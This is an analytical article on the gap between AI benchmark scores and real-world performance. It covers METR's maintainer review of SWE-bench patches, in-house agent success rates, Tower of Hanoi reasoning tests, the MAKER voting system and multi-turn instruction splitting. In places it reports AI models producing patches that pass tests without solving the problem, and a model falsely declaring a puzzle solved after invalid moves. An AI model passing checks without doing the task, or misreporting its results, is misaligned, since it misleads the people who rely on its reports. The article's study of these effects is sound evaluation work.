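Other choices in the study affect the gap. The human developers had often revised their patches after comments from colleagues, and a maintainer might recognise a change that the project had already merged. Both raise the human baseline and make the gap look wider. On the other hand, METR removed the agents' leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to expect new tests. All four passing patches in the 2025 comparison had too few tests, so requiring them could have widened the gap considerably.

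### Why maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A patch that doesn't solve the problem is a false pass by the benchmark's own standard, and better tests could catch it. A long-winded patch that works meets SWE-bench's requirements, but the maintainer is judging a larger task that includes code quality.

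The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both the tests and the maintainers, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, against 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4 but improved mainly in quality, so maintainer acceptance rose more than it had with Opus 4, even though the test score rose less.

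Maintainers rejected some patches over small matters. METR also asked them how close each patch was to something they would merge. When it counted any patch more than 80% of the way there as a success, the uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About 85% of the human patches reached that level.

METR also found that merge rates had improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. When METR kept only models that led the benchmark at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

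### Second drafts and unfair tests

The agents submitted each patch once and never saw the maintainers' comments. Human developers usually see such comments, and one like "you forgot the documentation" is often enough to get a fault fixed. A chance to revise would therefore raise the merge rate and narrow the gap, and better instructions at the start might do the same. For this reason, METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do. But every extra round of review takes up a maintainer's time, which a test score doesn't measure.

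METR also makes the gap look too wide by assuming that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. If they would have merged some of those patches, the true merge rate is higher than METR's figure. METR's own check found such a patch for only one of 27 tasks. By contrast, OpenAI's February 2026 audit found at least 82 faulty tasks among the 500, most with tests that can reject a reasonable solution.

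These findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a correct solution could fail the tests, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge one particular patch. The maintainers also rejected most of the patches that passed. The result of one task in 27 also comes from a very small sample and is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

The effect on the gap depends on how many of the failing patches maintainers would accept. If the models failed all 82 faulty tasks, and maintainers would accept those patches as often as the ones that passed, then maintainers would accept about 15% of all failing patches.

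| Failing patches that maintainers would accept | Corrected merge rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (METR's assumption) | 33% | 24 points |
| 3.7% (METR's check) | 36% | 22 points |
| 15% (based on OpenAI's audit) | 43% | 15 points |
| 19% (the most METR's check allows) | 45% | 12 points |

The gap gets smaller but doesn't disappear. Repairing the tests would widen it again, because unfair tests understate the difference between code that works and code that maintainers want. In the 15% case, fair tests would raise the test score by about 16 points and leave the corrected merge rate at 43%, so the gap would be about 31 points.

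The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The gap could be quite different today, especially if developers have trained newer models to write code that reviewers like.

### Messy tasks

Code review is only one way real work differs from a benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, lists 16 "messiness" factors. They include limited resources, irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, and instructions that don't explain how the result will be scored.

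A task gets one messiness point for each factor that applies. The paper's longer tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16 and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, but they were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones.

METR's 2025 patch review suggests that much of the difficulty of real tasks comes from the standard for accepting a patch. On METR's benchmark tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time when the task took a person an hour. On real tasks that averaged 1.3 hours, it passed the tests 38% of the time. This roughly matches its benchmark performance, so the programming itself was probably no harder than in the benchmark. Its success rate fell sharply when people judged the whole patch. However, the sample is too small to rule out a moderate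 difference in programming difficulty.

### Tasks from OpenAI's and Google's own staff

The AI companies can measure messy work directly, because their researchers hand it to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish such tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

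| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, so including them would more than double the unaided success rate. The rule against help accounts for a large part of the low score, as does the maintainers'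 single review in METR's study.

Google's published evidence is more mixed. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Google's engineers submitted over 35% more code through agents with the new model, while rollbacks fell by nearly a third. A rollback removes a change after people have accepted it, so fewer rollbacks suggest the extra code wasn't worse. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says humans remain involved even as agents take over some parts.

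### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that real-world time horizons are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam uses an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%, and estimates from ECI, an index of benchmark scores, that the best model available on 1 September could do 26.7-hour tasks at that rate. That is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's in-house tasks, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which is about 9 minutes. Naam takes the Google figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

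Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers' need for tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, which are tidier than most real work, even in computing. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's in-house horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend had predicted.

The ratio of 133 exaggerates the difference because it compares the best model of the time with whatever models OpenAI's staff were using. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The 26.7-hour figure is also an estimate from other benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure.

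An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete. Staff sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. In this invented example, the same agent works on two sets of tasks:

| Length of task | Success if every task is possible | Success if 16% are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 79.8% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 75.6% |
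| 4 hours | 80% | 67.2% |

The agent's 80% horizon falls from four hours to just under ten minutes, although its ability hasn't changed. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. Nobody has published the share of tasks at OpenAI or Google that are impossible, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to such tasks.

The two kinds of horizon may also be based on different measures of task length. METR times skilled people who are mostly new to the task, while an estimate for an OpenAI researcher may assume someone who knows the code well. Wijk and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. If the same held at OpenAI, the ratio would fall from 33 to between about 2 and 7.

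Time horizons normally differ widely between kinds of work, so a short horizon on one kind of task doesn't make a long horizon on another wrong. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models saw the screen poorly.

The slower growth inside OpenAI is harder to interpret. Researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which lowers the success rate, but they also learn which jobs to do themselves, which raises it. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks avoids both effects.

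Naam is still right about the benchmark's limits for employers. Someone deciding how much work to leave with an agent overnight has to account for vague requests and impossible jobs, because they're part of the work. For that decision, OpenAI's 46% is more useful than a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. To find out how much of the gap is due to the agents, METR could time a sample of the in-house tasks, and OpenAI could record which failed tasks a colleague would also have failed.

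## The Tower of Hanoi: one long answer, a program, or a million small steps

Real work combines long tasks with vague requests and demanding reviewers, so it is hard to tell which of these lowers a score. With the Tower of Hanoi, researchers can change a task's length and keep everything else the same. The puzzle has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

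To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the nine onto it. Moving nine disks works the same way, and so on down to one. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A simple program can check an answer of any length.

In 2025, researchers gave language models this puzzle in three ways, asking for the full list of moves, a program that prints the list, or one move at a time.

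### The full list of moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The prompt explained the rules and asked for a list of moves, each giving the disk, the peg it left and the peg it went to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator then carried out the moves. It accepted any legal route to the goal but failed an answer for a single illegal move.

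Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was close to zero with a few more. With eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came early, around move 40. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the algorithm and the models only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

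A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows one such failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model running without extended reasoning, gets the first 22 moves of a seven-disk puzzle right. On move 23 it moves disk 5, although every odd-numbered move in the shortest solution moves the smallest disk. It then lists 40 more invalid moves and stops at move 63, about halfway through the required 127, with the statement that all the disks are on the last peg.

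### What the critics objected to

The first objection was about space. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, which gives these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

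With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could write out the answer for 13 or more disks, and its reasoning also uses some of those tokens.

Lawsen also found a mistake in the river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which mathematicians had already shown to be impossible. The simulator marked every answer to these cases wrong, including any that correctly called the puzzle impossible. Like an unfair coding test, these cases break task validity because even a perfect solver fails.

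Lawsen then changed the required answer to a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models were right nearly every time, in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later described the whole reply, most of which Claude Opus wrote, as a joke full of errors. Even so, anyone can check the token arithmetic, and the proof about the boat doesn't depend on Lawsen.

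In the post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan describes repeating the Hanoi test and reading the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed a wrong solution without working through it. Chan saw the shorter working as good judgement, which seems generous because the model submitted a wrong list when it could have declined. But since the model skipped the working, its failures at these sizes are poor evidence about how well it can keep track of disks.

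*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) attributes the failures to the ban on tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed the river crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some runs it labelled solvable puzzles impossible. When it could write and run Python code, it solved the same case by searching through the possible crossings. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the error and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o had the same tool but submitted an invalid solution.

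### Failures that the objections don't explain

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, removing the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion because the collapse starts well below those sizes. An eight-disk answer needs only about 2,550 of the 64,000 available tokens. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen conceded that the models stopped succeeding long before they ran out of tokens. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the full list of moves and never reached the limit.

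Another suggestion was that models inevitably make an error in a long answer because they choose tokens with some randomness. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by turning the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1. The model then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with randomness it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) split the work by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. This avoided long answers, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

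The river crossing results were very different when every puzzle had a solution, and they show that the length of an answer is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but they follow a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is far shorter but few sequences of crossings work.

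The move list tests whether a model can carry out the method for hundreds of steps, while the program tests whether it can state the method, although Shojaee and colleagues point out that it may be repeating it from its training data. Both they and Marcus compare the program to using software in an exam that asks students to do integrals by hand. That comparison is fair if the examiner wants to test working by hand, but someone who just needs the solution would prefer the program, which is also much easier to check because a person can read it in a minute. Much of the argument over whether the models "reason" arises because nobody has specified which of these abilities the word covers.

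All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the puzzle size at which they collapse varies by model. Marcus mentions a report that o3-pro, a stronger model, could sometimes solve at least one of the puzzles. The eight-disk failures are therefore weak evidence of where the best models would fail today.

### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) presented MAKER, a three-part system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning.

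The first is an extreme form of task decomposition, with one move per call to the model. Each prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. A program copies that position into the next prompt, so the model never receives the rest of the history.

The second part is voting, in which the program repeatedly asks the model the same question and counts identical replies until one reply leads every other by *k* votes. Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3, so a step finishes after three votes if they all agree. If one of the three differs, the leading reply is ahead by only one and needs at least two more votes.

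Finally, the program rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. The model was wrong in about one in 1,000 short replies, but in about one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted replies instead of repairing them, as many systems do, because they had noticed that formatting mistakes often came with muddled reasoning.

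### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose the model gets each step right independently with probability *p*. If all *s* steps must be right, the chance of success without voting is *p*ˢ. With one error per 100 steps, the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰. To have an even chance, the model could make only about one error per 1.5 million steps.

For voting, Meyerson and colleagues consider the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If the rival got *j* votes, the right answer got *j* + *k*, so this sequence has probability *p*ʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʲ. Now swap every vote. The rival wins instead, and the swapped sequence has probability *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ʲ⁺ᵏ. Dividing the second by the first gives ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ, whatever *j* is. Every way for the right answer to win has one such mirror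 image, so the rival's total chance of winning is also ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times that of the right answer. The two chances add up to 1, which gives:

chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The chance of completing the whole task is this number to the power *s*. When *p* is 0.99, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer:

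| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Increasing the lead from three to four raises the chance of success from 34% to 99% and takes only a third more computation. The actual model made about one error in 1,000 steps. At that rate, a lead of two gives a 35% chance of success and a lead of three gives 99.9%, so three was enough.

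The total cost also grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, *s*. At *p* = 0.99, raising the lead from four to five allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of *s*, and the total cost with *s* log *s*. The votes on a step can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows in proportion to *s*.

This voting would be much less efficient if each call covered *m* moves, because two votes would agree only if they matched on every move, and most attempts would be wasted. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, reaching the same lead would cost 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹ times as much as with one move per call. At *p* = 0.99, that is 2.7 times as much for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 times as much for 1,000. In this calculation, splitting the task leaves the accuracy of each move unchanged but makes correct votes common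 enough to agree after few attempts.

### Errors that voting can't fix

The formula applies only if the right answer is more likely than the rival on every step. If the model picks the right move on some step only 40% of the time, more voting makes that step less reliable. A required lead of three votes gives the right result 23% of the time, and a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. With a lead of three, one such step among the million would limit the whole run to a 23% chance of success.

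Meyerson and colleagues looked for such steps before the full run. They ran the model twice on each of 10,000 sampled steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. That was encouraging, but a sample of this size could easily miss a few hard steps among a million.

The full run did contain some correlated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps. Meyerson and colleagues found far more such steps when they included very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies reduced the number of such steps, which mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. The right move eventually won every time, but the formula's assumption that errors are independent held only approximately, even in a puzzle with simple rules.

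### What people supplied

MAKER's success depended on work that people did beforehand. They defined a step as one move and put a strategy that works for any even number of disks into every prompt. This well-known strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each prompt also gave the current position and the previous move, which were all the model needed to apply the strategy without planning.

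This probably explains much of the difference from Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' result. They also split the puzzle into short requests, but used prompts close to Apple's originals, so the model had to work out which moves led towards the goal. The lack of voting is unlikely to be the main reason for their failures. With one error per 1,000 steps, a system without voting would still solve eight disks about 77% of the time. But the models were different, and a proper test would run MAKER with and without the strategy. The strategy alone wasn't enough, since the models Apple tested collapsed when they had the algorithm but had to write out all the moves in one answer.

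The puzzle has other convenient features. A few numbers describe the whole position, so nothing important is lost between calls. Two correct replies are always identical, so a program can count votes by comparing text, whereas two good paragraphs or bug fixes usually differ. Because the strategy fixes the right move for every position, Meyerson and colleagues could measure *p* on a sample and choose *k* before paying for the full run. They acknowledge that this may be harder on other tasks. They also accept that a short program could solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to find out whether a model can carry out a million steps.

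MAKER is strong evidence that unreliable steps can add up to a reliable whole when someone can define small steps with one right answer each. It is weak evidence about work where the hard part is finding those steps. (Whether splitting helps on less tidy tasks is a separate matter, and there it often lowers the score.)

### Does the error rate stay the same?

The formula *p*ˢ assumes that a step is equally likely to go wrong in long and short tasks. Khan and colleagues suggested that the collapse in Apple's results might be just this kind of accumulated error. If so, each extra disk should roughly square the success rate, because a longer Hanoi solution contains the next shorter one twice. A model that solves five disks 97% of the time should solve eight disks 78% of the time and ten disks 37% of the time. Even a model that solves five disks only 90% of the time should solve eight 42% of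 the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost perfectly, but from eight disks up, almost none of the solutions in its working were correct. It also made errors earlier in some longer puzzles, getting past move 100 with ten disks but going wrong before move 50 with 12.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found a similar effect in a controlled experiment. Qwen3-8B had to do a chain of small calculations, each starting from the previous result. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the task went from 48 to 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

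When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. MAKER restarts in this way at every move. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per step hardly changed as they added disks, because each prompt stayed short. The constant error rate in their formula therefore comes partly from the decomposition, and one shouldn't expect it when a model writes a long answer in one go. Restarting needs a correct intermediate result, which Zhao could supply and MAKER got by voting.

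Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context, which is another reason errors may build up. This can't change the chance of a perfect run, because the effect starts only after the first mistake. It matters when an agent could still notice and repair a mistake, because that mistake makes further ones more likely. Voting removes most errors before they reach the next call.

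Nobody knows how many steps an ordinary agent task has, so the philosopher Toby Ord used the time a person would take to do it instead. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life, which is also the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 39 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than two minutes.

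In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR measured 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons, so success falls off sooner than the model predicts and then declines more slowly. Zhao reports that in 2026 Ord concluded instead that the chance of failure per minute probably decreases as a task continues.

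Zhao shows that the same pattern can arise without any such decline, because tasks differ. In an invented example, an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. Its chance of failing per minute stays constant within each task. Yet across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon is about ten minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy tasks account for most of the successes at longer lengths.

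Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the chance of failure falls over the course of a task. For several of the strongest models, it seemed to rise. But this reading assumes that the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task, and that assumption failed in Zhao's own experiment. Testing it on realistic work would require tasks of different lengths that begin the same way, and a record of whether each run was still correct at a fixed point.

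## When splitting the work or the instructions lowers the score

MAKER could solve the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time because every prompt contained everything the next move required, but few real tasks can be divided so cleanly. A user who explains a job over several messages splits the instructions, which the model then has to combine. When a system plans a job and assigns the steps separately, it splits the work, and each step needs the right results from earlier ones. In controlled comparisons, both kinds of splitting have often lowered the score.

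### One instruction in several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one school mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Each later message adds one fact, such as his speed, his target or the melting. For most tasks, another model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The conversation ended when the model being tested answered correctly or the user ran out of pieces.

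Cutting up an instruction also changes its wording, which might confuse a model by itself. As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message as a list. Across 15 models, scores on the list averaged 95.1% of the scores on the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces came one at a time, models lost 39% of their score on average. This is a relative loss, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55. GPT-4.1 was one of the strongest models in the study:

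| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The split version even had an advantage, since a model could answer several times and needed to be right only once. In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less consistent when an instruction was split in two, and splitting it further made little difference.

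### Lower ability or less consistency

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which is roughly its score on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When instructions were split, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that the models' scores dropped mostly because the models became less consistent.

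That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. Four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction, but in only three when it gets the instruction in pieces. The 90th percentile is 100 in both cases, so aptitude hasn't changed, while unreliability has risen from 0 to 100. The success rate has fallen by 70 percentage points, and the measure counts the whole drop as unreliability. The figures do show that the models could usually still find the right answer in some runs.

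Removing the randomness from the models' word choice cut GPT-4o's unreliability on whole instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8. But with split instructions, about 30 points remained, even when the simulated user's randomness was also removed. Some variation persists at that setting, and in a conversation a one-word difference in an early reply can change the replies that follow.

### The cost of an early guess

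Suppose a model answers the snowball problem after the fourth message, before it receives the last one, which adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. It divides 60 by 20 and gets 3 hours. After the last message, it should start again. Jay makes 20 snowballs and loses 8 each hour, so he needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours. A model that adjusts its first answer instead might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that making 24 more takes another 1.2 hours. Its new answer of 4.2 hours is too low because snowballs also melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

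In the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first answered in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it first answered in the final fifth. Models may answer early on problems they understand badly, so this comparison doesn't prove that early answers cause failures. But models also seemed to build on their old attempts. The correct programs they eventually wrote in these conversations were 27% longer than the correct programs they wrote from whole instructions.

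A test in which the user repeats everything in one last message is better evidence. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o had these average scores:

| What GPT-4o received | Score |
|---|---|
| All pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 90.9 |
| One piece per message, then all the pieces again | 76.6 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |

Repeating the pieces recovered 17.5 of the 31.8 points lost. The other 14.3 points are harder to excuse, because the last message contained the complete instruction and the only difference from the top row was the earlier conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss when users revise their requests. Eight models solved the final task less often after a changing dialogue than from a single message, and a correct statement of the final request recovered only part of the loss.

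*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of deleting a model's old replies. It replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and generated the last reply again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points. The effect varied widely by task, with a gain of 22.3 points on calls to software tools and a loss of 13.3 points on code, where an earlier draft is probably often worth keeping. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the deletion turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those changes must be luck, since reruns of the same conversation also differ.

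Deleting the replies still leaves the user's facts scattered over several messages, which may be why deletion helped much less than repetition. Scattered facts and old guesses both seem to lower the score, in proportions that depend on the task.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a rival account, attributing the drop to models misreading what the user wants rather than to any lack of ability. Having a second model rewrite the user's messages as one explicit instruction reduced the loss considerably. This fits the control in the original experiment, where models did well when given all the pieces together. But users need an assistant to put scattered remarks together, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability.

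### Newer models

The models in the original study date from 2025 or earlier. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

Li and colleagues ran the same six kinds of task in September 2026. Splitting the instructions lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score had dropped by about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' experiment. Because the same model's results differed this much between studies, a smaller drop in a newer study isn't enough to show that models have improved. Comparing models within the 2026 study is safer, and there GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped less than GPT-4o's.

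Extended reasoning seems to help more than it used to. In 2025, scores for the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as those for the other models. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, reports that switching on reasoning raised scores by 7.1 to 14.0 points in all five model families that allow it. The gain was smallest on tests of whether a model avoids acting too early.

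*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for the whole instruction before answering, and then to answer as they would have if it had come in a single message. On split instructions, the score of the small model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. This suggests that much of the loss comes from a habit that developers can correct, at least for conversations that follow the pattern of the experiment. Real users don't always supply every missing fact, and a model that waits for a complete instruction may have to decide when it has one.

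Splitting a question across several messages can also lower answer quality in systems that search documents before they answer. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that each require several facts, and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. A message like "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire" is a poor search query on its own because it doesn't specify what "it" is. One method, a traditional keyword search, did better with only the latest message, perhaps because the extra words added noise.

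The control also gave a different result here. For some search methods, much of the loss appeared even when all the pieces were in one message, so the rewording caused that part. In other cases, the search found the right documents but the model failed to combine them.

### Splitting the work between several calls

In all these experiments, the model got its instructions in pieces whether or not that suited the task. A system that plans its own work starts with the whole task and can choose where to divide it.

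Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, compared several ways of doing this with GPT-4o-mini. The model could work step by step within one call. It could also write a plan in one call and carry out the steps in further calls, either in order or with independent steps in parallel. These are the average scores over five runs:

| Task | One call, step by step | Plan, then steps in order | Plan, with parallel steps |
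|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 93.5 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 50.1 | 52.1 | 48.0 |
| Python functions | 86.2 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 49.6 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| Story with 10 trivia answers | 51.3 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 63.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 |

Breaking a mathematics problem into steps is still very useful. The model scored only 32.8% on grade-school problems without the step-by-step prompt. Almost all of the benefit came from working in steps, and moving those steps into separate calls did not raise the score further. The parallel method also used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods, and on the story with five trivia answers, planning and then working in order used more than ten times as many.

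Separate calls helped most with the trivia stories, in which the model has to work the answers to several questions into one piece of writing, and each question can be answered independently. With ten questions, the parallel plan did almost as well as with five, while the sequential plan lost most of its advantage.

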